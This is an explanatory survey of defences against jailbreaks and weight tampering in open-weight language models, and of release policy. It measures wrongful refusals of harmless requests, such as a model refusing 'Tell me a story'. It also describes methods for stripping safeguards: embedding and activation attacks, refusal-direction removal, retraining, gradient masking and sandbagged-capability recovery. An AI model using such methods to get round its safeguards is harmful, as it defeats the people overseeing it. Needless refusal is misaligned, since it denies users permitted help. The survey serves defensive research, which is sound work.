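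R2D2 generated its training attacks with GCG, a token search that took 2,565 forward passes and 5 backward passes per attack. In *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024) replaced the search with a signed-gradient attack on the request's embeddings. This attack has no candidate tokens to test, so it took only ten forward and ten backward passes. Processing one training batch took 3.2 seconds instead of 1,568, and the whole training needed at least 299 times less computation.

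The training attack could move each embedding by only 5% to 10% of the average embedding's length. Swapping one token for another usually moves the embedding much further, so text attacks mostly fall outside the set of perturbations the model trained on. The training still made all five tested models more resistant to text attacks on average. Phi-3-mini and Mistral remained vulnerable to PAIR, in which a second language model keeps rewriting a request until it works. A variant based on preference training stopped every attack on Phi-3-mini, but the test had only 40 requests. If these were independent trials, the true success rate could still be as high as 7% (at 95% confidence).

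Xhonneux and colleagues also trained a model using attacks computed in one step instead of ten, and it resisted text attacks about as well. One-step training had left Qin and colleagues' image classifiers with no protection against a strong attack. A strong embedding attack would have shown whether Xhonneux and colleagues' model had the same weakness. Schwinn and colleagues' embedding attack broke two models trained for robustness.

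### Wrongful refusals

A model can learn to resist attacks by refusing too much. Xhonneux and colleagues found that an R2D2 model refused "Tell me a story" but answered "Could you please tell me a story?" It also answered a harmful request if the user asked politely. The model had apparently learned to refuse commands, because nearly all the harmful requests in its training data were commands. The problem didn't show up on common benchmarks because their questions aren't in the chat format that triggers refusals. The embedding-based method caused far fewer such refusals, but it still involved a trade-off between robustness and usefulness. Among seven versions of Gemma trained with different settings, some were highly robust but useless, while others were slightly more capable than the original but less robust.

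In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024) moved the training attack from the embeddings to the activations. They reasoned that activations represent a request more abstractly, so training there might remove the causes of unwanted behaviour more thoroughly. Their attack perturbs the activations at four layers, only at the token positions of the request, to make the model give a specific harmful answer.

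They combined this with embedding attacks and tested the result on Llama 3 8B. Prefilling succeeded 6.8% of the time, compared with 48.8% on the original model and 13.5% after ordinary refusal training. GCG succeeded 0.9% of the time, compared with 19.7% on the original model and 3.9% after refusal training. The model still answered 99.8% of harmless requests, but its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, fell from 63.8% to 61.3%. None of the six attacks in the evaluation optimised embeddings or activations.

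A third method needs no search at all. Yu, Do and colleagues (2024), in *Robust LLM Safeguarding via Refusal Feature Adversarial Training*, remove the refusal direction from the model's activations during training and teach the model to refuse without it. The direction changes as the weights change, so they recompute it every few steps. This adds about half a forward pass to each training step. They compared the method, ReFAT, with the earlier ones on Llama 3 8B:

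| Llama 3 8B, % | GCG succeeds | Removing the refusal direction succeeds | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 27.1 | 53.3 | 97.2 |
| R2D2 (token search) | 22.5 | 43.9 | 90.2 |
| Training on embedding attacks | 11.8 | 36.5 | 96.6 |
| Training on activation attacks | 9.1 | 45.0 | 98.0 |
| ReFAT | 13.3 | 10.4 | 97.6 |

The harmless requests in this test sound risky but aren't. ReFAT's training data included 150 requests of the same kind, which probably helped it on this test. The share answered fell further on Mistral 7B, from 92.4% to 88.4% with ReFAT, to 83.6% with embedding attacks and to 80.0% with R2D2.

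ReFAT does well when an attacker removes the refusal direction because it trains the model with that direction removed. The more informative results come from the other methods, where training on embedding or activation attacks more than halved GCG's success rate but helped much less against an attacker who edits activations in a way the training hadn't covered.

Yu and colleagues justify their shortcut by arguing that removing the refusal direction is close to the worst perturbation an attacker could find. They compared it with 99 random vectors of the same length, and directions from the last few layers ranked near the top. This is weak evidence, because a direction could have a larger effect than all 99 and still be far from the worst case. In the earlier linear example with 4,096 coordinates, the best perturbation had 64 times the effect of a typical random one. Some GCG prompts also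 got past ReFAT by making the model answer in Italian or in slang.

### Circuit breakers

Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, tried to make a defence that would not depend on the kind of attack. Whatever input an attacker uses, they argued, the model must pass through certain internal states to write a harmful answer, so training should disrupt those states. They run harmful text through the original model and through the copy they are training. If *h* is an activation in the original and *h*′ the corresponding one in the copy, training minimises

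max(0, cos(*h*, *h*′)) on harmful text, and ‖*h* − *h*′‖ on harmless text

The first term is zero once the two activations are at right angles. When the trained model starts to write something harmful, its activations should differ from their usual values, and the output often becomes nonsense.

In the original evaluation, embedding attacks succeeded on 15.7% of requests for Mistral 7B, down from 92.1%, and on 9.6% for Llama 3 8B, down from 80.4%. Wrongful refusals in a set of real user conversations rose from 2.0% to 3.4% for Mistral and from 2.2% to 6.2% for Llama.

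In the same results, PAIR succeeded 23.3% of the time on Mistral with circuit breakers, more often than the embedding attack. A PAIR prompt is also a sequence of embeddings, so the embedding attack in the evaluation must have been well short of the strongest possible.

Schwinn and Geisler (2024), in *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*, confirmed this within weeks. After they made a few simple changes to the embedding attack, it succeeded against the circuit breakers every time. They advise caution in reporting high robustness to attacks with no limit on the perturbation. A second re-test, *Breaking Circuit Breakers*, found that an attack guided by the model's internal activations also broke the defence easily, while changing only the target opening worked moderately well.

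Circuit breakers do make other attacks harder. *AmpleGCG-Plus* (2024), which generates adversarial text in bulk, got past them on only 10 of 520 requests. *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (2026) tested them on a model trained to hide an ability. A fixed change to the activations recovered 99% of the hidden performance without circuit breakers and none with them. The paper's explanation is that circuit breakers disrupt the activations again in every forward pass, so later layers undo a fixed change made earlier. An attacker who optimises the input separately for each request can adapt to this disruption, because the gradient includes its effect.

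A more basic objection to the training loss is that activations at right angles needn't produce different behaviour. Easley and Farquhar deliberately trained models in which identical answers had activations with a cosine similarity near 0 or −1, while very different answers had a similarity above 0.99. A model with circuit breakers could therefore, in principle, meet the training goal and still have another way to write the harmful answer.

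### How a curved loss can hide a harmful output

A defence can also defeat a gradient attack by making the gradient misleading. Suppose an attacker can change one input coordinate *e* by up to 1, and the loss on the harmful answer is 5 − 4*e*. The slope at the start is −4, so the attacker keeps raising *e* and ends with a loss of 1. Now suppose that training adds a small ripple, and the loss becomes

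5 − 4*e* + 0.2 sin(50*e*)

| | Slope at the start | Loss where small steps end | Loss at *e* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the ripple | −4 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| With the ripple | +6 | 4.91 | 0.95 |

The slope at the start now points the wrong way. An attacker who takes small steps lowers *e* slightly and gets stuck in the nearest dip, where the harmful answer has a probability of 0.7%. At *e* = 1, the harmful answer still has a probability of 39%, slightly higher than without the ripple. An attacker who compares the loss at points one full ripple apart would see it fall from 5 to 4.50 and know to increase *e*. Starting from several places or averaging gradients over nearby points can also help the attacker.

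This is gradient masking, which can make a defence look strong until someone changes the attack. The re-tests of circuit breakers are consistent with gradient masking but don't prove it, because a badly chosen attack can also fail against a model with informative gradients. To tell the two apart, researchers would have to measure the loss around the inputs where the first attack got stuck.

Even if near-linearity helps attackers, making a model less linear doesn't necessarily protect it. The ripple makes the model much less linear, so the first-order approximation now predicts a loss of 11 at *e* = 1 instead of 0.95. It would also make a one-step attack fail, but anyone who finds the right input can produce the harmful answer as easily as before.

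Qin and colleagues showed that testing with a weak attack can make the worse of two defences look better. On one CIFAR-10 network, accuracy under a weak attack was 56.8% with ordinary adversarial training and 54.2% with their method, which makes the loss more linear. Under their strongest attack, accuracy was 48.8% with ordinary adversarial training and 51.1% with their method.

Even a linear loss with a small gradient gives less protection against embedding-space attackers, because they can move their vectors any distance. If a logit rises steadily in some direction, however slowly, they can keep moving the vectors that way. Small gradients should make them move the vectors further, but stopping them altogether would require that no input vectors produce the harmful answer.

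### Changing how the model represents a request

*Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* describes a defence, LIRA, that aims to give the model's later layers similar input whether a harmful request is disguised or plain. Easley and Farquhar take harmful requests that the model already refuses and add their own bypass, which makes it comply. They then train the model to refuse these requests even with the bypass, matching the original model's responses without it.

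Let *b* be the plain request, *m* the same request with the bypass and *r* the refusal. If *p*₀ stands for the original model's predictions and *p*θ for those of the model in training, the loss is the average of

KL(*p*₀(*b*, *r*) ‖ *p*θ(*m*, *r*)) + KL(*p*₀(*b*, *r*) ‖ *p*θ(*b*, *r*))

KL divergence measures how much one probability distribution differs from another and is zero when they are the same. The first term covers only the tokens of the response. The second term keeps the model's behaviour unchanged on requests without the bypass.

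A model could lower this loss by changing only how it produces its response. To prevent that, the method blocks gradients through the computation at response positions, so the weights are updated only through the computation at request positions. Training without this block was much less effective against embedding attacks, as was training through the response positions instead.

The stronger version, AdLIRA, adds an adversarial game between layers:

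1. The middle third of the network trains on the LIRA loss while the other layers stay fixed.
2. The first third then trains to bring back the original harmful answers, without disturbing the model's behaviour on harmless requests.
3. The middle third trains again, now against the new representations that the first third has produced.

In the embedding-attack experiments, the middle layers get five updates for each update to the early layers. As in ordinary adversarial training, one side searches for failures and the other removes them, but here the search changes weights instead of perturbing one request at a time. Easley and Farquhar hope this uncovers weaknesses that many requests share. In a final stage, the model trains against representations saved from all the rounds.

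They attacked three models, each with several defences:

| Embedding attacks that succeed, % | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Released model | 86.9 | 95.3 | 93.8 |
| Gradient difference | 89.8 | 93.9 | 57.8 |
| Circuit breakers | 52.3 | 93.7 | 65.6 |
| LIRA | 18.1 | 75.0 | 40.6 |
| AdLIRA | 9.6 | 49.2 | 28.1 |

On Gemma 2 9B, AdLIRA was much more effective against text attacks. An attacker with ten tries at each request succeeded 1.5% of the time, compared with 57.1% on the released model and 22.2% with circuit breakers. AdLIRA caused no wrongful refusals and lowered the model's MMLU score by 0.2 percentage points. The side effects were larger on Gemma 2 2B, with 3.1% wrongful refusals and a loss of 5.9 points on MMLU.

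The attacker in the table could change every coordinate of the request's embeddings. Easley and Farquhar also tested weaker attackers. The weakest controlled 1/32 of the coordinates, which in Gemma 2 9B means the same 112 of the 3,584 coordinates in each embedding. Even this attacker succeeded more often against the released model and the models trained with gradient difference or circuit breakers than the attacker with full control did against the model trained with AdLIRA.

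Fort's formula suggests why 112 coordinates are enough. At 16 bits each, they hold 1,792 bits. If the attacker needs 20 bits of input for each bit of output, and the vocabulary has about 256,000 tokens, one embedding can determine about five output tokens. The target in these attacks was 16 tokens long, so a request of four tokens would be enough.

All these attacks also had to discard the smallest coordinates of the gradient. Without that restriction, nearly every attack succeeds, so the 49.2% and 28.1% figures measure resistance to a restricted attacker. The cutoff was five times as high for Gemma 2 2B as for Gemma 2 9B, which may be part of why the smaller model looks so much safer.

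The cutoff could also distort the comparison between defences. Easley and Farquhar treat it as a minimum step size, but it applies to the gradient. A defence that makes gradients smaller will therefore push more of them below the cutoff. Small gradients can mean that the model responds less to the attacker's changes, or they can be a form of masking, and the success rates don't distinguish between the two. AdLIRA's advantage on text is more convincing because human graders who didn't know which defence they were judging decided whether those attacks had succeeded.

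### Work from 2025 and 2026

Much of the later work on embedding-based training uses it to protect against text attacks. *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (2026) describes several examples, including MixAT, which adds some token attacks to the embedding attacks and takes a similar amount of compute to training on embedding attacks alone. Fu and colleagues found in 2025 that training against adversarial suffixes of one length can protect against much longer ones, and that the protected length grows as the square of the training length.

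*Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (2026) gives a mathematical explanation of why perturbing embeddings during training helps against text jailbreaks. It analyses a simplified transformer in which both the attention and the map from inputs to embeddings are linear. The paper assumes this linearity to make the proofs possible, so the result isn't evidence that full-sized models are nearly linear.

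Embedding attacks don't always make better training data than text attacks. *SecPO* (2026) trains Llama 3.1 8B to resist prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a document or web page that the model reads. After six kinds of training on embedding attacks, between 2.2% and 7.0% of injections still succeeded, compared with 1.8% after training on a fixed set of text attacks with no search. The paper's other experiments therefore use text attacks, which are also the only kind an attacker can send in this setting.

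Researchers seldom check whether protection against one attack carries over to others. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) notes that many methods target a single kind of attack and are tested only narrowly. Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives*, see the field repeating a mistake from the previous decade, when researchers proposed many improvised defences and later evaluations found flaws in most of them.

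### What a convincing claim would have to show

A failed attack is evidence of robustness only if the attack could have succeeded. *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (2022) proposes a way to check this for image classifiers. The tester modifies the defended model so that adversarial examples certainly exist, then checks whether the attack finds them. For one defence that nobody had yet broken, the original attack scored 0.04 out of 1. A coding error had been changing part of the network during the evaluation. For another, the attack scored 0.26 because it targeted the classifier and ignored a detector that was part of the defence.

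A tester could do something similar with a language model by training a copy of the defended model to comply whenever its input contains a certain vector. If the attack can't make that copy comply, its failure on the real model is weak evidence that the defence works. The attack must also target the whole defence. Zou and colleagues added a probe that reads the model's activations and stops harmful answers, which cut the success rate of embedding attacks on Llama 3 8B from 80.4% to 12.2%. They point out that their attacker didn't know about the probe and didn't try to fool it.

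Some comparisons can reveal a weak attack using existing tools. An embedding attack should succeed at least as often as the best text attack on the same model, and giving it more steps or starting points shouldn't make it less successful. If random perturbations like those of Dubey and colleagues succeed more often than gradient-based attacks, the gradients may be masked. Testers should keep increasing the attacker's effort until the success rate levels off, and report the rate at each level of effort.

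For a model with public weights, the test should not limit which coordinates the attacker controls, how large the perturbation is or how precise the gradient is. It should include attacks that change the request's embeddings and attacks that append vectors to it, with several target openings for the response. People other than the defence's developers should choose the attacks, as Schwinn and Geisler did for circuit breakers.

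The same evaluation has to measure how often the model refuses harmless requests, using the chat format and wording similar to that of the harmful requests. It also needs enough requests to support the claim. If no attack succeeds on 100 independent requests, the true success rate could still be about 3%. Showing that the rate is below 1% would take about 300 requests, again with no successful attacks.

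## What does this mean for releasing weights with safety tuning?

Refusing under every possible embedding-space attack would not by itself make a model safe to release, because anyone who downloads it can also retrain its weights or edit its activations while it runs. An attacker needs only one method to work, so the model's protection depends on the easiest method that succeeds.

Retraining a model only to remove its refusals takes few resources. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) rewarded OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b for complying with unsafe requests. Its refusal rate fell to nearly 0%, and it kept its general abilities. They also note that people have published "uncensored" versions of many open models. A defence that stops novices but not experts therefore fails once an expert shares a modified copy.

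Making a model less linear wouldn't solve this problem. If a developer made Llama 2 so curved that the 1.2-second embedding attack needed 1,000 times as many gradients, the attack would still take only 20 minutes. The attacker could also retrain the model instead of attacking the embeddings.

Conversely, defences against retraining may leave other routes open. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* argues that people who run a model themselves can manipulate its prompts or internal representations at "much lower cost" than changing its weights. Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, applied well-known attacks that involve no retraining to models with such defences. Success rates rose from below 10% to between 16% and 96% on three benchmarks.

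### What safety tuning still does

*On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes average-case safety from worst-case security. The first is about whether an ordinary user might end up with an unsafe model by accident, and the second is about whether any adversary can remove the safeguards. Safety tuning mainly helps with average-case safety, which matters because most users never attack a model. How much it helps depends on the model. In the tests by Dubey and colleagues, Llama 3.1 8B refused most harmful requests when nobody attacked it, while Mistral 7B answered nearly all of them.

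Safety tuning also helps companies that host an open-weight model behind a text interface. Their customers can't submit vectors or change the weights, and the companies can add filters and monitoring. But unlike with a proprietary model, attackers can download the same weights, search for adversarial text on their own copy and paste it into the hosted version.

Ordinary retraining can undo a model's safeguards. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) used circuit breakers to suppress a model's knowledge of hazardous biology. The protection quickly disappeared when they retrained the model on Wikipedia text unrelated to biology. A company that adapts an open model to its own documents should therefore test the safeguards again.

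For some tasks, the safeguards on recent open models offer little resistance even to plain-text prompts. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused offensive cybersecurity tasks, but a few repeat attempts were enough to get past the refusals, according to *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026), by the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI). Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from trying to develop exploits or attack networks, according to *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), by UK AISI and its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

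### Training a model to resist retraining

Some researchers have tried to build safeguards that survive changes to the weights. Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, extended adversarial training to this problem. Their method, TAR, starts with an unlearned or safety-tuned model and minimises

*a* · E[*S*(attack(θ))] + *b* · *R*(θ)

Here θ is the model's weights, and attack(θ) is the weights after a simulated attacker retrains them. *S* is low if the safeguard still works after the attack, and E is the average over simulated attacks. *R* keeps the model's other behaviour close to normal, and *a* and *b* set the balance. Calculating exactly how the attacker's changes depend on θ may not be feasible, so the method treats each attack as adding a fixed change to the weights.

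The choice of *S* mattered greatly. When Tamirisa and colleagues rewarded a high loss on hazardous text, the model learned to disrupt only the attacker's first few steps, and the attacker soon recovered. Rewarding high entropy, which means spreading probability across many tokens, hindered the attacker throughout the attack.

They tested TAR against 26 retraining attacks, most of them 500 steps long. The table shows accuracy on WMDP-Bio, the multiple-choice test of hazardous biology, and on unrelated subjects from MMLU:

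| Llama 3 8B, accuracy in % | Unrelated subjects | Hazardous biology | Hazardous biology after retraining (average) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 67.3 | 70.5 | 70.5 |
| RMU | 65.8 | 31.2 | 64.9 |
| TAR | 54.7 | 28.1 | 35.2 |

After retraining, the RMU model had 88% of the original model's advantage over guessing, which scores 25%, and the TAR model had 22%. However, TAR also lost 12.6 percentage points on unrelated subjects. TAR was less effective at protecting refusals than at limiting this recovery. After retraining, jailbreaks succeeded 63.9% of the time against TAR, compared with 72.5% against ordinary safety tuning.

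An average can also hide the most effective attack. TAR's 35.2% would be the same if one attack restored 70% accuracy and the other 25 averaged 33.8%, and a real attacker would use the one that worked. Tamirisa and colleagues themselves found that the defence was less reliable against some forms of retraining that take less compute and update only a small number of added parameters.

Qi and colleagues reran three of the original attacks on TAR's released model, five times each, changing only the random seed. The best run of each attack restored accuracy to more than 60%. An attack that works in 30% of runs has an 83% chance of working at least once in five, so a defence that blocks only some runs offers little security against an attacker who can retry. RepNoise, a defence that pushes a model's representations of harmful text towards random noise, failed in the same way.

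Some attacks on TAR had failed because the gradients were extremely large at the start of retraining, which probably caused updates that damaged the model. When retraining started more gently, it went smoothly and recovered the knowledge. This resembles gradient masking, except that the attacker is searching through weights instead of inputs.

The side effects were also larger than the original tests suggested. The TAR model's score on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, fell from 74.4% to 4.8%. The model often gave nonsensical answers to harmless biology questions such as "What is microbiology?" It also complied with 32.2% of one set of harmful requests, up from 22.2% before the defence.

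Qi and colleagues want developers to make narrower claims about such defences, but don't conclude that the defences are worthless. Makers of safes already make narrow claims. A TL-15 rating means that a safe can withstand an expert with common burglary tools for 15 minutes. A comparable claim about a model would specify what kinds of retraining the model withstands, with how much computing and over how many attempts.

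### Leaving dangerous knowledge out of pretraining

O'Brien and colleagues instead tried to stop a model from learning hazardous biology at all. They listed terms from papers on the subject and flagged every pretraining document with two or more of those terms. Their stronger filter removed all the flagged documents, about 8.4% of the main pretraining set. A weaker version used a small classifier to restore harmless documents in the final phase of training. Filtering took less than 1% of the compute used for training.

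They trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on the filtered data and found no loss of unrelated abilities. They then retrained the models on papers about the hazardous topics. The filtered models still showed substantial resistance after 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens, more than ten times as much retraining as earlier defences had withstood.

This is probably because retraining has to teach a filtered model the knowledge, whereas an unlearned model often still contains it. For the same reason, filtering limits what an embedding-space attack can recover.

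But 10,000 steps isn't much in absolute terms. The retraining took about 17 hours on two Nvidia H200 processors, and a forum post, *tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit*, estimates the cost at about $200. O'Brien and colleagues expect good training data to be a bigger obstacle than computing. The WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000 to make, and they contain only fairly harmless stand-ins for dangerous information. This obstacle would shrink if someone published a suitable dataset.

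Filtering also fails if someone gives the model the missing information. When O'Brien and colleagues put a relevant abstract in the prompt, the filtered models answered questions about it well. Adding circuit breakers prevented this, but no combination of defences withstood an attack that combined retraining with a supplied passage. But a person who can find the right passage could read it without the model, so the model may add little.

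The evidence for filtering pretraining data applies to knowledge, not to behaviour in general. When other researchers filtered out toxic text, the resulting models were sometimes easier to attack. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a model needs precise facts to explain a laboratory method, but not to write an insult or agree to a harmful request. If so, filtering can't replace safety tuning. The models O'Brien and colleagues tested were also small, had no chat training and were trained on only 550 billion tokens.

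OpenAI's experience with gpt-oss shows that milder filtering may do little. Besides filtering hazardous text, the company cut several biology datasets roughly in half. Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a model of similar general ability whose training data had no such cut. After they trained both not to refuse, the two did about equally well on biology.

### Estimating the worst case

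Testing gives only a lower bound on the harm a model can do, because a better attacker might succeed where the testers failed. In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) therefore propose attacking a model's activations and weights even if the developer plans to offer only text access. They compare this to the safety margin in buildings, which engineers design to bear several times the expected load.

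They applied eight unlearning methods to Llama 3 8B, saved versions from different points in training and added one published model, which made 65 in all. They then attacked each model with five text-based methods and six tampering methods, including an embedding-space attack. Every attack had to work across many questions, which kept it from simply supplying the answers. The table shows WMDP-Bio accuracy for the best version from some of the unlearning methods:

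| WMDP-Bio accuracy, % | Before attack | Best text attack | Best tampering attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 70 | 75 | 71 |
| Gradient difference | 25 | 27 | 67 |
| RMU | 26 | 34 | 57 |
| Circuit breakers | 26 | 28 | 66 |
| TAR | 28 | 29 | 36 |

The tampering attack shows that the model with circuit breakers kept most of this knowledge, although a developer who tested it only on text would conclude that it had lost nearly all of it. No retraining attack took more than 16 steps, and for six of the eight methods, a single step restored over 25 percentage points. TAR resisted the attacks best, but its model often produced text that wasn't fluent.

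On 64 of the 65 models, the better of two retraining attacks recovered at least as much as the best text attack. The UK AI Security Institute then tried its own text attacks, whose details most of the research team didn't know, and the pattern held for 60 models. Retraining therefore gives a cautious estimate of what text attackers might achieve in future, although the exceptions show that it isn't an upper limit. All these models came from Llama 3 8B, so the pattern may differ for models that didn't.

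For an open-weight release, the estimate is more direct because attackers can use the same methods as the testers. It can still be too low if the testers have less skill, money or data than the attackers.

### How developers and governments judge releases

Before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI tried to estimate how dangerous a well-funded attacker could make it. Wallace and colleagues assumed the attacker had strong technical skills, suitable data and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but could not train a similar model from scratch. They removed the model's refusals, then trained it on cybersecurity challenges and on biology tasks that used a web browser.

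OpenAI judged the retrained model by two standards. The first was an absolute threshold called High capability, which a model reaches in biology if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. OpenAI's internal safety advisory group reviewed the tests and concluded that even the retrained model fell short of High in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. The second standard was marginal risk, the danger that a release adds to what existing models make possible. On most biology tests, another open model already scored at or near the level of gpt-oss.

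The comparison with other open models probably overstated gpt-oss's marginal risk, since Wallace and colleagues didn't retrain those models. But under a marginal-risk standard, a series of acceptable releases, each slightly more dangerous than the last, can add up to a large increase in risk, which an absolute threshold guards against.

OpenAI's study was unusual. A month earlier, *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) had found no sign in public disclosures that developers of open-weight models were comprehensively testing what their models could do without safeguards. Meta generally did not publish quantitative estimates of dangerous capabilities for its Llama models.

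Governments now run some of these evaluations themselves. UK AISI and CAISI published their assessment of Kimi K3 on July 23, 2026, four days before Moonshot's deadline for releasing the weights. On average, the model completed 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated attack on a company network with no active defenders, compared with 28.5 for the most capable US models. It finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts. The assessment describes the model's capabilities but includes no recommendation for or against release.

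How far open-weight models lag behind closed ones depends on the test. On short cybersecurity tasks, UK AISI found that DeepSeek V4-Pro matched a closed model released five months earlier. CAISI put the same model about eight months behind overall, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*. Common methods for such assessments are still in development. NIST, the US standards agency that includes CAISI, is taking comments until February 2027 on draft practices for evaluating uplift, the extra help AI gives people with a task.

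### Arguments for and against release

The main argument against releasing a capable model is that the decision is permanent, while a developer who waits can still release the model later. The risk can also grow after release, as people find better ways to retrain the model or connect it to new tools.

Waiting also gives defenders time. UK AISI found that the leading open models in its study were four to seven months behind the best closed models in cybersecurity, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. Defenders with access to those closed models can use that time to find and fix weaknesses before attackers get similar abilities without safeguards.

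Attackers already use open models. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre has seen more AI-assisted attacks since September. The agency attributes the attacks' lower cost largely to widely available hacking software combined with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers", so closed models contribute too. The agency also found that attackers were exploiting familiar weaknesses, and that the tools gave typical attackers no new capabilities. This is evidence that open models make attacks cheaper and faster, but not that any particular release made new kinds of attack possible.

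The benefits of release are easier to see. People can run an open model without sending their data to the company that made it, and can adapt it to their own work. The developer can't change or withdraw a model that others have come to depend on. Open models also make power over AI less concentrated. They can be much cheaper, which helps attackers as well as other users. A long cybersecurity test cost UK AISI about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro.

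Releasing weights helps safety research too, because most outside researchers can study gradients and activations only in open models. Much of what they learn also applies to closed models, whose developers can use it to improve their defences.

Both sides can accept that whether to release a model's weights depends on what the model can do once its safeguards are gone. Weak safety tuning is a poor reason to withhold a model that falls well short of dangerous capabilities even after determined retraining. If a model does have such capabilities, attackers can remove even strong safety tuning for far less than the model cost to train, so the tuning does little to justify releasing it.

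### What the linear account would change

If models turned out to be nearly linear over the distances that attacks cover, the case for or against release would hardly change. Several decisions about testing and training would:

| Decision | If the linear account is true | If it is false |
|---|---|---|
| Whether to release weights | Judge the model after retraining | The same |
| Whether to filter pretraining data | Depends on the knowledge at stake | The same |
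| How to screen for embedding attacks | One gradient per request gives a good estimate | Use many steps and several starting points |
| How to train against these attacks | One-step attacks may be enough | One-step attacks risk gradient masking |

The choice of screening test matters most in practice. A one-gradient test would take little enough compute to run throughout training, and could immediately show whether a change had weakened refusals. But one-step attacks did far worse than ten-step attacks in the experiments by Ciosek and colleagues. Until someone shows that a model is close enough to linear, a developer who relies on one gradient may badly underestimate its vulnerability.

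The linear account would be more useful for protecting a hosted model that reads images than for protecting a released model. An attacker might alter a picture that someone else's AI assistant will read, and would have to keep each change small so that people don't notice it. Suppose the logit for refusing is 7 higher than the logit for complying, and the absolute values of this gap's gradient with respect to the pixels add up to 700. If the model is linear over that range, the attacker must change every pixel by 7/700, or 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1, or change some pixels by more. Halving the gradient would double the change they have to hide. It would do much less for a released model, because its attackers don't need to keep their changes small.
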